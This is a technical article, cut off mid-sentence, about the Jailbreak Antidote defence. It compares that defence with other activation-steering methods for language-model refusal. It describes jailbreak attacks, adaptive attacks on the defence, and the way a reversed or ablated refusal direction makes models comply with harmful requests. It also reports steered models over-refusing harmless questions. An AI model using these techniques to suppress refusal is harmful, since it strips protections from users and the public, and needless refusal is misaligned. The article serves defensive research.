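# Guobin Shen's Jailbreak Antidote compared with other methods that steer language models from inside

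## What Jailbreak Antidote does and what its authors reported

Jailbreak Antidote is a method for making a large language model harder to trick into giving harmful answers. It adds a fixed list of numbers to the model's internal state while the model runs, without changing the model's weights or the user's prompt. Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) reported that changing about 5% of that state blocked most jailbreak prompts on nine models and only slightly reduced the quality of ordinary answers.

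Guobin Shen wrote the paper with Dongcheng Zhao, Yiting Dong, Xiang He and Yi Zeng, and they presented it in April 2025 at ICLR, a machine learning conference. The paper lists all five as members of the Brain-inspired Cognitive Intelligence Lab at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation. It also lists everyone except Xiang He at the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, the Beijing Key Laboratory of Artificial Intelligence Safety and Superalignment, and the Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence.

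### Hidden states, jailbreaks and steering

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model represents each token as a list of numbers, usually a few thousand, called the hidden state or activation. Each number is one dimension, which Shen and colleagues also call a neuron. The hidden state at the last token of a prompt matters most for this method because the model computes the first word of its answer from it. Harmful and harmless prompts also looked most different there when the team compared token positions.

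Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around that training. Some jailbreaks ask the model to play a character without rules. Others append near-gibberish found by automated search, or put the request in the past tense, such as by asking how people used to make explosives. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, define the attacker's task as finding a prompt P such that JUDGE(LLM(P), G) = True, for a given model LLM and harmful goal G. Because the definition includes a judge, a jailbreak's success rate depends on who or what judges the responses.

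Activation steering changes a model's behaviour by altering its hidden states while it produces an answer. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) uses "steering" only in this sense, not for prompt-writing or changes to the weights. Braun (2026) summarises the observation behind the technique in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*: many concepts, including refusal, seem to correspond to directions in the space of hidden states, and moving a state along such a direction changes how strongly the model shows the behaviour. Steering usually needs less data than retraining and takes little compute to apply.

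Shen and colleagues favour Jailbreak Antidote because it requires little computation. They argue that filters that look for suspicious text miss attacks written in fluent language, and that defences that add text to the prompt slow the model down. Retraining is expensive, and an operator cannot adjust the result from one moment to the next.

### The method step by step

Shen and colleagues started from plots of Llama-3.1-8B's hidden states for benign prompts, harmful prompts and two kinds of jailbreak. In early layers, benign and harmful prompts were mixed together, and the jailbreaks formed their own clusters, probably because of their odd style. In deeper layers, the benign and harmful prompts separated, and the jailbreaks lay between them. The team concluded that a jailbreak works by moving the hidden state of a harmful request towards the benign region, and that pushing it back should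 restore the refusal. The intervention itself is a better test of this idea than the plots, which the team drew with t-SNE. That method flattens thousands of dimensions into two and distorts large distances, so the jailbreaks' position between the other two groups is suggestive at best.

The preparation happens once for each model. The team ran a public collection of harmful and harmless instructions through the model and recorded the hidden state h at the last token, at each of a chosen set of layers. For each layer they then pooled all N recorded states, subtracted the mean h̄, and computed the covariance matrix:

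C = (1/N) Σ (h − h̄)(h − h̄)ᵀ

The eigenvector of C with the largest eigenvalue is the first principal component. Geometrically, it is the line through the cloud of points along which the points spread out most. This is the safety direction, d. Nothing in the calculation uses the labels "harmful" and "harmless". The direction separates the two groups only if the difference between them is the largest source of variation in the pool, which is a reasonable bet for a collection built from two contrasting groups but not a guarantee. (Other steering methods find their directions differently.)

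The next step discards most of d. Shen and colleagues noticed that a few of its entries are large and most are close to zero, so they built a mask m of ones and zeros:

mᵢ = 1 if |dᵢ| ≥ τ, and 0 otherwise

Jailbreak Antidote sets the threshold τ so that it keeps the largest k% of entries. The main experiments use k = 5, chosen after preliminary trials. In a model with 4,000 dimensions per hidden state, this changes 200 entries at each chosen layer.

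When a new prompt arrives, the method replaces the last-token hidden state at each chosen layer with

h′ = h + α (d ⊙ m)

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The model then carries on from h′ as if nothing had happened. The vector d ⊙ m is the same for every prompt, so the only extra work is one addition per layer. Since d has length 1, the strength α would be exactly the distance the state moves if the mask kept everything; with the mask the move is shorter.

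The name "safety direction" can mislead. A positive α pushes the state towards the region where *harmful* prompts lie, because the model has learned to refuse those prompts. Principal component analysis does not determine the sign (d and −d are equally good answers), so whoever implements the method has to check which way the vector points. A negative α makes the model more compliant, and the authors acknowledge that this turns the defence into an attack.

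Shen and colleagues calculated d without jailbreak prompts so that the direction would generalise and test material would not leak into the defence. A direction fitted to one attack's strange suffixes might capture the look of those suffixes, and a high score against that attack would then be weak evidence that the defence works against others. They also checked that the instructions used to find d did not duplicate the test requests. Overlap in wording was very low (a cosine similarity of 0.038, where 1 means identical word profiles). Similarity in meaning, measured with the language model BERT, was 0.768. They find this reassuring because the harmful and benign halves of the test benchmark score 0.840 against each other, but that comparison is lenient because Chao and colleagues deliberately matched the two halves by topic.

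### How the authors tested it

Shen and colleagues tested nine chat models from the Gemma, Phi, Qwen and Llama families. The models were current in 2024 and had between 2 billion and 72 billion parameters. For harmful requests, they used the 100 misuse requests in JailbreakBench, which cover ten categories drawn from OpenAI's usage policies.

The team disguised these requests with ten attacks. Five were popular role-play prompts from the website Jailbreak Chat, and two rewrote the request in the past or future tense. The other three were automated: GCG, which uses the model's gradients to find a suffix; PAIR, which has a second language model keep rewriting the request; and a random search over prompts. For the main comparison, the team reused prompts that had already succeeded in earlier studies instead of running the attacks afresh against each defence. This made it practical to test many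 combinations of models, attacks and defences, but Chao and colleagues warn that reused prompts give only a lower bound on what a determined attacker could achieve. The main results are therefore upper bounds on how well the defences protect a model.

Shen and colleagues ran six other defences on the same prompts. In-Context Learning adds examples of good behaviour to the prompt, and Self-Reminder adds a reminder to be responsible. Paraphrase rewords the prompt before the model sees it. Perplexity Filter rejects text that looks statistically unnatural. SmoothLLM makes several randomly altered copies of the prompt and combines the model's answers to them, and SemanticSmoothLLM does the same with rewordings that keep the meaning.

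The defence success rate (DSR) is the percentage of jailbreak prompts that fail to obtain a harmful answer. Shen and colleagues had Llama-3-70B rate every answer from 1 to 10, using a judge prompt written for the PAIR attack. They counted only a 10, an answer that fully violates the guidelines and covers the task comprehensively, as a jailbreak. An answer rated 8 or 9 counted as a successful defence, so a DSR of 100% does not mean that the model refused every request or that every answer was harmless.

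This judge may also have refused to rate some answers. When Chao and colleagues compared judges against human experts, they had to write a new prompt for Llama-3-70B because it often refused to respond to the PAIR prompt. Shen and colleagues do not report how often their judge refused, or how they scored answers that received no rating. If they counted those answers as "not a 10", every DSR in the study is somewhat too high, including those of the undefended models.

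Shen and colleagues measured usefulness with AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 ordinary user instructions. A judge model compares two systems' answers to each instruction, and the win rate is the average probability that it prefers the system under test (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024, *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*). A system compared with itself scores 50%. Here the opponent was the same model without any defence, so 50% means no change. (*Jailbreak Antidote* describes the win rate as the share of prompts on which the defence left performance unaffected, which does not fit a baseline of 50%.) Few of AlpacaEval's instructions resemble harmful requests. The team did not use JailbreakBench's 100 harmless requests, each paired by topic with a harmful one, which its creators included to catch models that refuse too much.

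The strength α differed by model. Shen and colleagues found the range within which each model's answers stayed coherent and sampled 20 values from it. They do not explain how they chose the value used for each result in the main comparison.

### Results on the 2024 models

The figures below are percentages from the main comparison, averaged over the ten attacks. They include SemanticSmoothLLM because it was the strongest alternative to Jailbreak Antidote on most of the models.

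| Model | DSR, no defence | DSR, Jailbreak Antidote | Win rate, Jailbreak Antidote | DSR, SemanticSmoothLLM | Win rate, SemanticSmoothLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 29.2 | 71.8 | 52.0 | 74.5 | 31.8 |
| Phi-3-mini | 53.2 | 79.6 | 52.2 | 70.5 | 27.6 |
| Qwen-1.5-7B | 29.2 | 71.8 | 52.0 | 74.5 | 31.8 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 55.3 | 95.5 | 51.6 | 81.9 | 32.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 68.9 | 99.4 | 53.0 | 88.1 | 31.8 |
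| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.1 | 78.0 | 51.9 | 86.6 | 26.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 54.5 | 78.1 | 47.4 | 79.4 | 33.9 |
| Llama-3-70B | 61.4 | 100 | 53.5 | 83.9 | 34.0 |
| Qwen-2-72B | 62.7 | 93.9 | 52.8 | 72.3 | 30.4 |

Jailbreak Antidote raised the DSR on every model, by 15 points (on Llama-3.1-8B) to 43 points. On Llama-3-70B, no attack produced an answer rated 10. SemanticSmoothLLM still had the higher DSR on four of the nine models, but its win rates were near 30, meaning the judge preferred the undefended model's answers about two times in three. Perplexity Filter's win rates stayed close to 50, but its DSR barely rose above the undefended model's. Of the seven defences, only Jailbreak Antidote combined a large gain in DSR with a win rate between 47.4 and 53.5.

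Eight of its nine win rates are above 50, but this slight apparent improvement is probably noise. If the judge had chosen at random on each of the 805 instructions, the standard error would be about 1.8 points, and every score in the column is within two standard errors of 50. Answer length doesn't seem to explain the result either. Dubois and colleagues showed that longer answers raise raw win rates. One GPT-4 model scored 22.9 when they asked it to be concise and 64.3 when they asked it to be verbose. With their correction for length, Jailbreak Antidote's win rates ran from 47.8 to 53.6, almost the same as without it. On Llama-3-8B, the only model for which the team reported standard tests, scores also held steady on general knowledge (MMLU, 67.4 against 66.7) and common-sense reasoning (HellaSwag, 82.5 against 82.2).

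The table's rows for Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-1.5-7B need care because the ICLR proceedings print the same eight DSR values for both models, one for the undefended model and one for each of the seven defences: 29.2, 54.1, 69.7, 30.5, 36.1, 74.5, 46.5 and 71.8. The win rates also match, apart from a difference of 0.1 for Perplexity Filter. The preprint has the same repetition, and neither version mentions it. Both rows are among the four on which SemanticSmoothLLM came out ahead.

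Shen and colleagues suggest that larger models benefit more because they can encode more information about safety. Their figures give this limited support. Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B are the same size and come from the same developer, yet ended 21 points apart. Qwen-2-7B also did slightly better than Qwen-2-72B, which is ten times larger. Much of the variation must come from something other than size, perhaps how each developer trained its model to refuse.

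Jailbreak Antidote also made models more resistant to jailbreaks when they had already been retrained for safety. Other researchers had retrained a version of Llama-3-8B this way, and Jailbreak Antidote raised its DSR from 77.0 to 99.6. It raised the DSR of a retrained Gemma-2-9B from 64.2 to 83.6. In both cases, steering the original model gave a higher DSR than retraining it without steering.

### Running time and attacks aimed at the defence

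Finding the direction took 39.6 seconds for Gemma-2-2B and about five and a half minutes for Qwen-2-72B, on one or two Nvidia A100 processors. After that, steering barely changed the running time on AlpacaEval, where the steered models took 0.97 to 1.04 times as long as the unsteered ones. On the jailbreak prompts they took 0.79 to 0.98 times as long, but only because a refusal is shorter than a harmful answer. SmoothLLM and SemanticSmoothLLM were much slower because they process many more tokens for each query.

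Shen and colleagues also ran a harder test in which the attacks could adapt to the defence. They fixed the direction, the mask and α, then used GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN (a genetic algorithm that produces fluent jailbreak prompts) to generate new prompts against the steered model. They tested Llama-3-8B and two older models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B. The defence raised the DSR of Llama-2-7B against GCG from 46% to 83%, and defended DSRs ranged from 83% to 95% across all nine pairs of model and attack. On Llama-3-8B, GCG succeeded 7% of the time, compared with an average of 0.6% for the reused prompts. Adaptation therefore helped the attacker somewhat, though the paper does not report how many attempts each attack was allowed.

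The undefended baseline in this test is surprisingly weak. A DSR of 46% means GCG succeeded against plain Llama-2-7B more than half the time. Chao and colleagues, using a different judge prompt, measured a 3% success rate for the same attack on the same model. With a baseline like theirs, the defence would have had almost no successful attacks left to block.

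## The safety direction compared with earlier steering directions

The safety direction is one of the steering vectors that researchers have been building since at least 2022. They usually build one by running a model on text that shows some behaviour and on text that does not, then taking the difference between the hidden states. The methods vary in how much text they use and in how they condense it into one vector. Jailbreak Antidote condenses it in an unusual way that could, in principle, miss the difference between harmful and harmless prompts altogether.

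### Vectors made by subtraction

The simplest method needs only two prompts. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, ran a model on a prompt with the property they wanted, such as "Love", and on one with the opposite property, such as "Hate". They recorded the hidden states h₊ and h₋ at one layer, then added the difference to the hidden states of a new prompt, scaled by a coefficient c:

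h′ = h + c (h₊ − h₋)

They call this activation addition. With a vector made from the word "weddings" and a blank prompt, GPT-2-XL (a 2019 model) used wedding-related words in more than 90% of its completions at the best layer, compared with about 2% without the vector. Less concrete properties were harder to change. On Meta's OPT model, the method lowered the average toxicity score from 0.134 to 0.112 and made the text noticeably less fluent.

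A vector from one pair contains every difference between the two prompts, including accidental ones. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, averaged over hundreds of pairs so that the accidents would largely cancel out. Each pair consists of the same multiple-choice question followed by two different answer letters, one that matches the behaviour (c₊) and one that does not (c₋). If a(p, c) is the hidden state at the answer letter for question p, and D is the set of pairs, the vector is

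v = (1/|D|) Σ [a(p, c₊) − a(p, c₋)]

For refusal, the team measured the probability that Llama 2 13B gave to the refusing answer, which was 0.78 without steering, 0.86 with the vector added and 0.56 with the vector subtracted. Adding the vector may have had a smaller effect partly because the probability had less room to rise. When a system prompt had already raised it to 0.95, adding the vector lowered it slightly, to 0.92.

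Choosing a letter is not the same as turning down a request. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, note that the multiple-choice vector changed refusal in multiple-choice tests but not in long answers. They built their own vector from plain requests, 128 harmful and 128 harmless, by subtracting one group's mean hidden state from the other's:

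r = mean(h | harmful) − mean(h | harmless)

"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" computes its refusal direction as a difference of means, subtracting the model's average activation on harmless prompts from its average on harmful ones. It calculates a candidate at every layer and at each of the formatting tokens that follow a user's request. It then tests the candidates on 32 further prompts of each kind and keeps the one that controls refusal best while changing other behaviour least.

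Arditi and colleagues did this for 13 chat models with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. Adding the vector made the models refuse harmless requests, from a sample of 100, that they would normally have answered. Gemma 7B, asked for three health benefits of yoga, declined on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Removing the direction made the models stop refusing harmful requests, which is causal evidence that refusal depends on that direction. The team present this as proof that such a direction exists, not as a study of the best way to find it. They acknowledge that the direction might represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal.

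### Representation engineering and the principal component

The closest ancestor of Jailbreak Antidote is an experiment by Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*. Representation engineering has two parts: "reading", which looks for a direction that tracks a concept such as honesty, and "control", which changes hidden states along that direction. To read harmfulness in the model Vicuna-13B, the team took 64 harmful and 64 harmless instructions and paired them. They calculated the difference between the hidden states in each pair, scaled it to a standard length, and found the first principal component of all the differences:

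v = first principal component of {hᵢ − hⱼ}

The resulting vector separated harmful from harmless instructions with over 90% accuracy, even when the team added text that jailbroke the model. The team then used the vector as a defence against an automated suffix attack. Adding it raised the share of harmful requests that the model refused under attack from 16% to 81%. It also caused over-refusal, lowering the share of harmless requests that the model answered without any attack from 94% to 86%. A conditional version did slightly better, with the model refusing 83% of harmful requests under attack and answering 88% of harmless ones without it. This version uses h′ = h + sign(hᵀv) v, which pushes each state further towards whichever side it is already on.

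Zou and colleagues also compared their vector with a variant of activation addition. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, Llama 2 13B scored 35.9% unsteered, 38.8% with activation addition and 42.4% with a principal-component vector for honesty. Calculating a new vector for each question raised the score to 54.0% but took more than three times the computation.

Jailbreak Antidote also uses a first principal component, but computes it from the pooled hidden states rather than from differences between pairs. This is risky, as a two-dimensional example shows. Suppose the hidden states of harmful prompts have a mean of (1, 0) and those of harmless prompts a mean of (−1, 0). Within each group, the variance is 0.25 on the first axis and 4 on the second. The second axis could be something like topic, which varies a lot from prompt to prompt but has the same average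 in both groups.

The difference of means is (1, 0) − (−1, 0) = (2, 0), which points along the first axis, as it should. To find the principal component, pool equal numbers of both groups. The mean of the pool is (0, 0). Its variance on the first axis is the variance within the groups plus the contribution from the gap between them, 0.25 + 1² = 1.25. On the second axis there is no gap, so the variance stays at 4:

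C = [1.25, 0; 0, 4]

The first principal component is therefore (0, 1), and both groups average zero along it. Adding any multiple of it to a jailbreak's hidden state changes the topic coordinate but not the harmful–harmless coordinate.

The principal component agrees with the difference of means when the gap between the means is large enough. If the means were (a, 0) and (−a, 0), the variance on the first axis would be a² + 0.25, which exceeds 4 once a is above about 1.94.

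Pairing also helps, but random pairing is not enough in this example. With randomly chosen pairs, the average squared difference is 2² + 2 × 0.25 = 4.5 on the first axis and 2 × 4 = 8 on the second. These sums ignore the rescaling of each difference. They also assume that the order within pairs varies, because principal component analysis subtracts the average and would otherwise remove the gap. Pairing raises the first axis from 31% of the second to 56%, but the second is still larger. The first becomes larger only if the two prompts in a pair resemble each other, with a correlation above about 0.44 on the second axis. This fits the observation by Zou and colleagues that pairing can help when the two texts are alike in everything except the target concept.

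### Whether real hidden states avoid the problem

Training a model to refuse harmful requests probably makes it represent them very differently from harmless ones, so the gap may well be large enough. The separate clusters in Shen and colleagues' t-SNE plots are encouraging, but t-SNE distorts distances, so the plots can't show along which axis the representations vary most.

Shen and colleagues provide better evidence in their appendix. For four models (Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-70B, Phi-3-mini and Qwen-2-7B), they plotted heatmaps of hidden states multiplied by the safety direction. Harmful and benign prompts clearly differ at the last token. In the two-dimensional example, the same plot would show no average difference. Steering along the direction also changed how often models refused, which would not happen if the direction reflected only topic.

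The first component could still reflect both harmfulness and something irrelevant. Shen and colleagues do not report the angle between it and the difference of means, or test their defence with the difference of means instead. How much the component reflects harmfulness probably also varies by layer. It is more likely to reflect something else in the early layers, where the plots show the two groups mixed together, and Shen and colleagues do not list the layers they steer.

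Other evidence suggests that the choice between the difference of means and principal components often matters little. Zou and colleagues compared several ways of finding a direction for utility, meaning how good or bad a situation is. They tested how well each direction predicted utility, how well it steered the model, and how much performance fell when they removed it. The difference of means did best overall, and principal components also did well. Logistic regression, a standard classifier, predicted utility best but barely changed the model's behaviour. However, Zou and colleagues warn that with few examples, the first principal component sometimes captures superficial features of the text.

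The difference of means has its own weakness, since it picks up anything that differs on average between the two sets of prompts, including their style. But its sign is definite, because it always points from harmless to harmful. Zou and colleagues use the labels to orient their principal component. For Jailbreak Antidote, the natural rule would be to reverse d whenever dᵀ(mean harmful − mean harmless) is negative. Each layer needs its own check, or pushes at different layers could work against each other. Shen and colleagues do not state a rule, but a positive α strengthened refusal in their experiments, so they must have oriented the vectors somehow. If that takes labels, it is hard to see what advantage the principal component has over the difference of means, which needs the same labels and less calculation.

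### What Jailbreak Antidote takes and what it adds

| Method | Material for the vector | Where the method adds it |
|---|---|---|
| Activation addition | One pair of prompts | One layer, from a chosen token position |
| Contrastive activation addition | Hundreds of pairs of answers to multiple-choice questions | One layer, at every token after the prompt |
| Representation engineering (harmfulness) | 64 harmful and 64 harmless instructions, in pairs | Layers where the vector reads the concept well |
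| Refusal direction | 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions | One layer, at every token |
| Jailbreak Antidote | Harmful and harmless instructions, pooled | Several layers, at the last token of the prompt |

Shen and colleagues credit Zou and colleagues' representation engineering and Turner and colleagues' activation addition as inspirations. They also took their harmful and harmless instructions from a public collection by Long Phan, second author on *Representation Engineering*. The fourth version of their preprint does not cite Arditi and colleagues, whose paper appeared ten months before the ICLR conference. This is a significant omission because Arditi and colleagues had already shown on 13 models that adding one vector to hidden states is enough to cause refusal.

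The direction is therefore the least original part of Jailbreak Antidote. The paper mainly adds the mask and much broader testing of this kind of vector as a defence. Zou and colleagues had tried theirs against two jailbreaks on one model, whereas Shen and colleagues used ten attacks and nine models. None of the six defences in Shen and colleagues' main comparison steers hidden states, so the results cannot show whether their vector is better than the earlier ones.

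### Harmfulness and refusal as separate directions

Jailbreak Antidote assumes that a jailbreak makes a harmful request look more benign inside the model. Earlier studies seem to disagree about whether this happens. Zou and colleagues could still read harmfulness from the hidden states of jailbroken prompts. Arditi and colleagues, who tested one adversarial suffix on the small model Qwen 1.8B, found that the suffix reduced the hidden state's alignment with the refusal direction to roughly the level of a harmless request.

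Yu, Do and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, tested the second finding more widely, using four kinds of attack on Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B. On average, successful attacks moved hidden states away from refusal along Arditi and colleagues' direction, far more consistently than expected by chance. When they reset the states' position along that direction to its average for undisguised harmful requests, the attacks mostly stopped working. These results support the idea behind Jailbreak Antidote more strongly than Shen and colleagues' own plots do.

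Adding a fixed vector is not quite the same as resetting, because the vector stays the same however strongly the model already leans towards refusal. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) identifies this as a major limitation of contrastive activation addition, and it applies equally to Jailbreak Antidote.

The disagreement may arise because harmfulness and refusal are different directions. According to a summary in *Minionese* (2026), Zhao et al. (2025) found a harmfulness direction at the tokens of the request and a refusal direction at the tokens after it, and their interventions showed that the two work separately. A jailbreak can suppress refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful, so Zou et al. and Arditi et al. could both be right.

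Shen and colleagues cannot separate a direction for harm from one for refusal with their data, because models usually refuse the harmful prompts and answer the harmless ones. Since they read the hidden state at the last token, their vector probably has more to do with refusal. If so, Jailbreak Antidote makes refusal more likely without using what the model may still represent about harm. AdaSteer, a later defence, steers along two directions. A vector's name is also weak evidence of what it represents. Happiness is not the opposite of refusal, but when Zou and colleagues added a "happiness" vector to Llama 2 13B, the share of harmful requests the model complied with rose from 0% to 100%.

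### One refusal direction or several

A further objection is that refusal does not depend on a single direction at all. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal vectors by gradient descent, a method that improves a vector in small steps. They rewarded vectors that controlled refusal and penalised those that changed other behaviour. In Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models, they found whole regions of working vectors, which they call concept cones. A cone contains every combination

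r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with each λᵢ ≥ 0 and at least one above zero

where the vectors b₁ to bₙ are at right angles to one another. The team found cones with up to five dimensions, though more of the vectors inside them worked poorly as the number of dimensions grew.

Directions at right angles need not be independent, because later layers can mix them. Wollschläger and colleagues found such mixing, so they set a stricter test, in which suppressing one direction must not change how strongly the other appears at any layer. Several refusal directions passed, although each new one tended to have a weaker effect than the last. The team caution that optimising them all towards the same target answers may have limited how distinct the directions could be.

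Their results also suggest that a better vector could improve Jailbreak Antidote. On XSTest, a benchmark for over-refusal, models steered with their optimised vector refused more harmful requests than models steered with the difference of means did at any given level of over-refusal. They did not test a principal component, but there is no obvious reason it would do better than the difference of means.

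The best reply comes from *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), which compares 11 categories of refusal, including refusals on safety grounds and refusals because a request is unclear or beyond the model's abilities. Each category has its own direction, with similar directions for related categories, yet steering along any of them produces much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal. The paper attributes this to a core of internal features that all the categories share, while other features affect the style of the refusal. An operator who only wants the model to refuse more often may therefore gain little by adding more of these directions. Cones even make the operator's task easier, because a rough method only has to find one of many acceptable vectors.

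This reply is less convincing against an attacker, who can choose which part of the refusal mechanism to weaken. Wollschläger and colleagues showed that changes to a prompt's text can suppress one of the independent directions, so a defence that pushes along a single vector might leave another route open. Yu and colleagues' results suggest that common attacks do not need such a route, but those attacks were not designed to get around a single-vector defence. Jailbreak Antidote blocked most of Shen and colleagues' adaptive attacks, which were designed to get around it but did not deliberately target other refusal directions.

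## Sparsity: whether 5% of the dimensions are enough

Shen and colleagues justify the mask by arguing that models represent safety sparsely. The argument combines three claims that need separate evidence:

- The safety direction has a few large entries and many small ones.
- Changing only the dimensions with large entries works as well as changing all of them.
- The model stores safety information in a small number of dimensions.

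### How concentrated the safety direction is

Shen and colleagues plotted the entries of the safety direction for six models and found long-tailed distributions. This alone proves little, because a vector of random numbers drawn from a normal distribution (a bell curve) also has many entries near zero and a few far from it. The relevant figure for the mask is the share of the vector's length held by the largest 5% of entries, which the team do not report.

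Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026), in *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, measured how concentrated refusal directions are in four models, computing each direction as a difference of means. The entries were roughly normally distributed, apart from heavy tails with one to eight extreme values per model. The largest 51% to 54% of the entries made up 95% of the squared length. With exactly normal entries the figure would be about 55%, so these directions were only slightly more concentrated than random ones. Jailbreak Antidote's direction could be more concentrated, since it is a principal component rather than a difference of means and comes mostly from other models.

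A large entry also doesn't necessarily mean that a dimension matters for safety. Shen and colleagues did not rescale the dimensions before finding the principal component, so it favours dimensions whose values vary a lot. If two dimensions separate harmful from harmless prompts equally well, but one takes values in the hundreds and the other takes values around one, the first will get a much larger entry.

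### Results for different values of k

Shen and colleagues varied k, the percentage of dimensions changed, on several models and published the results as graphs, without a table of values. On Llama-3.1-8B, changing 5% of the dimensions gave results "nearly identical" to changing 100%. At k = 0.5%, the defence did not meaningfully improve safety, which they attribute to changing too few dimensions. Choosing the dimensions with the largest entries beat choosing the same number at random in "the vast majority of cases". They also write that win rate "drops sharply" at k = 100%.

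That last result seems to contradict the near-identical performance of 5% and 100%, probably because the two results are plotted differently. The near-identical curves show win rate against DSR, with a point for each value of α. The sharp drop appears in graphs of win rate against α, which compare different values of k at the same α. Steering strength still varies with k in those comparisons, because the mask shortens the vector.

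### How much the mask shortens the vector

The size of this effect is easy to estimate if the entries of d are normally distributed. Let t be the cut-off, in standard deviations, beyond which a fraction k of the entries lie, and let φ be the normal density. The largest entries then hold this share of the squared length:

share = k + 2tφ(t)

For k = 5%, t is 1.96, so the kept entries hold 0.05 + 2 × 1.96 × 0.0584 = 0.279, or about 28%, of the squared length. Since d has length 1, the masked vector has length √0.279 = 0.53. A random 5% of the entries would hold 5% of the squared length on average, which corresponds to a length of 0.22.

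| Entries kept | Share of squared length | Length of the vector |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 1.00 |
| Largest 5% | 28% | 0.53 |
| Largest 1% | 8% | 0.29 |
| Largest 0.5% | 5% | 0.22 |
| Random 5% | 5% | 0.22 |

At the same α, changing all the dimensions moves the hidden state 1.9 times as far as changing only the largest 5%. Moving it farther lowers the win rate at any sparsity, so the win rate may drop sharply at k = 100% only because α was too high for the full vector.

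The same problem affects the comparison with random selection. The vector made from the largest 5% of entries is about 2.4 times as long as the one made from a random 5%, so it could do better simply because it shifts the model's activations further. The largest 0.5% of entries make a vector as short as the random 5%, so the failure at k = 0.5% might also be due to too small a shift. If the entries had heavier tails than a normal distribution, the vectors made from the largest entries would be longer, which would narrow the gap in length between 5% and 100% but widen the gap between the largest entries and random ones.

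Plotting win rate against DSR removes much of this difficulty. Each value of k traces its own curve as α rises, so the reader can compare win rates at the same level of safety. If the curves for 5% and 100% coincide, steering 5% of the dimensions gives the same trade-off as steering all of them. Shen and colleagues used such plots on several models to compare values of k, and to compare random selection with selecting the largest entries. They concluded that 1% and 5% gave a better balance than larger values. This is the best evidence for the mask, stronger than the comparisons at a fixed α.

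This result is also surprising. If the entries of d were normally distributed, the masked vector would point about 58° away from d. Moving the state as far along d as the full vector does would require an α 3.6 times as large, and the state would move 1.9 times as far in total. If movement in other directions did damage, a 5% mask should therefore perform worse than no mask. It performed about as well, which suggests either that the entries of d have heavier tails than a normal distribution or that the small entries are mostly noise.

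Two weaknesses remain. First, Shen and colleagues list one range of α per model, with no separate ranges for different values of k. A vector with 0.5% of the entries needs an α about 2.4 times as large to push as hard as one with 5%, so its curve may have stopped at an α too small to show how well the defence works. Second, the win rate is noisy and AlpacaEval contains few borderline requests, so two curves could look the same even if the model refuses such requests at different rates.

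### Later tests of sparse refusal vectors

No published paper appears to have repeated or disputed the comparison between 5% and 100%. *AlphaSteer* (2025) and *TERM* (2026) both include Jailbreak Antidote among the defences they compare, but they test the whole method, so their results cannot isolate the effect of the mask. The closest evidence comes from two 2026 studies of refusal vectors, neither of which cites Jailbreak Antidote.

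Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, set more and more entries of a steering vector to zero and measured how well the rest could still cause or suppress refusal in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B. The vectors kept most of their effect until about 80% of the entries were gone when the smallest were removed first, but only until about 40% were gone when entries were removed at random.

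Vector length could explain the difference between these two figures. If the entries are normally distributed, the largest 20% hold 65% of the squared length, while a random 60% hold 60%. If the team did not rescale the vectors, the effect began to fade at about 0.8 of the original length in both cases. Keeping the largest entries would then help mainly because it preserves the length with fewer dimensions.

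Cheng and colleagues also estimated how strongly a small change in each dimension would move the model towards the steered answer, then removed the dimensions with the least influence. The vectors kept most of their effect until about 85% of their entries were gone on Gemma, 88% on Qwen and 96% on Llama. Vector length cannot explain this result. In one test on Llama, keeping only 9 of a vector's 3,072 entries reduced its success at making the model answer harmful requests by about 5%.

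Very sparse steering is therefore possible, at least on some models, but the size of an entry is not the best guide to which dimensions matter. Jailbreak Antidote selects entries by size and removes 95% of them, well past the point where selecting by size began to weaken the steering in this study. Shen and colleagues could make up for a weaker vector by raising α, so the result does not refute them, but it suggests that they could improve the mask by choosing dimensions by their influence on the answer. The study used no jailbreak prompts and steered at every token, so its thresholds may not carry over exactly.

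Siu and colleagues found less sparsity. They removed the refusal direction from hidden states and counted how many harmful requests the model then answered, using 512 test prompts. The intervention kept over 90% of its effect when applied to about half of the dimensions, but at most half of its effect when applied to about 10%.

This evidence bears on Jailbreak Antidote less directly than it first appears to. The intervention measures how far a state lies along the refusal direction r, then subtracts that amount of r. As the team write the formula, the mask m applies only to the measurement:

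h′ = h − [((h ⊙ m) · r) / ‖r‖²] r

The subtraction still changes every dimension in which r has a nonzero entry. Jailbreak Antidote changes only a few dimensions and, unlike the subtraction, does not use the state to compute the change.

### Sparse weights and sparse features

Researchers also use "sparse" for two properties that have little to do with the number of dimensions changed. One concerns the weights, the fixed numbers a model learns in training. *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (Boyi Wei and colleagues, 2024) examines these partly by pruning, which means deleting weights. Each dimension of a hidden state passes through thousands of weights, so even a small set of safety-related weights could affect every dimension if they were scattered across the model. Shen and colleagues cite this work only in passing, as one of several inspirations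 for steering.

The other property concerns learned features. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train to rewrite each hidden state as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary:
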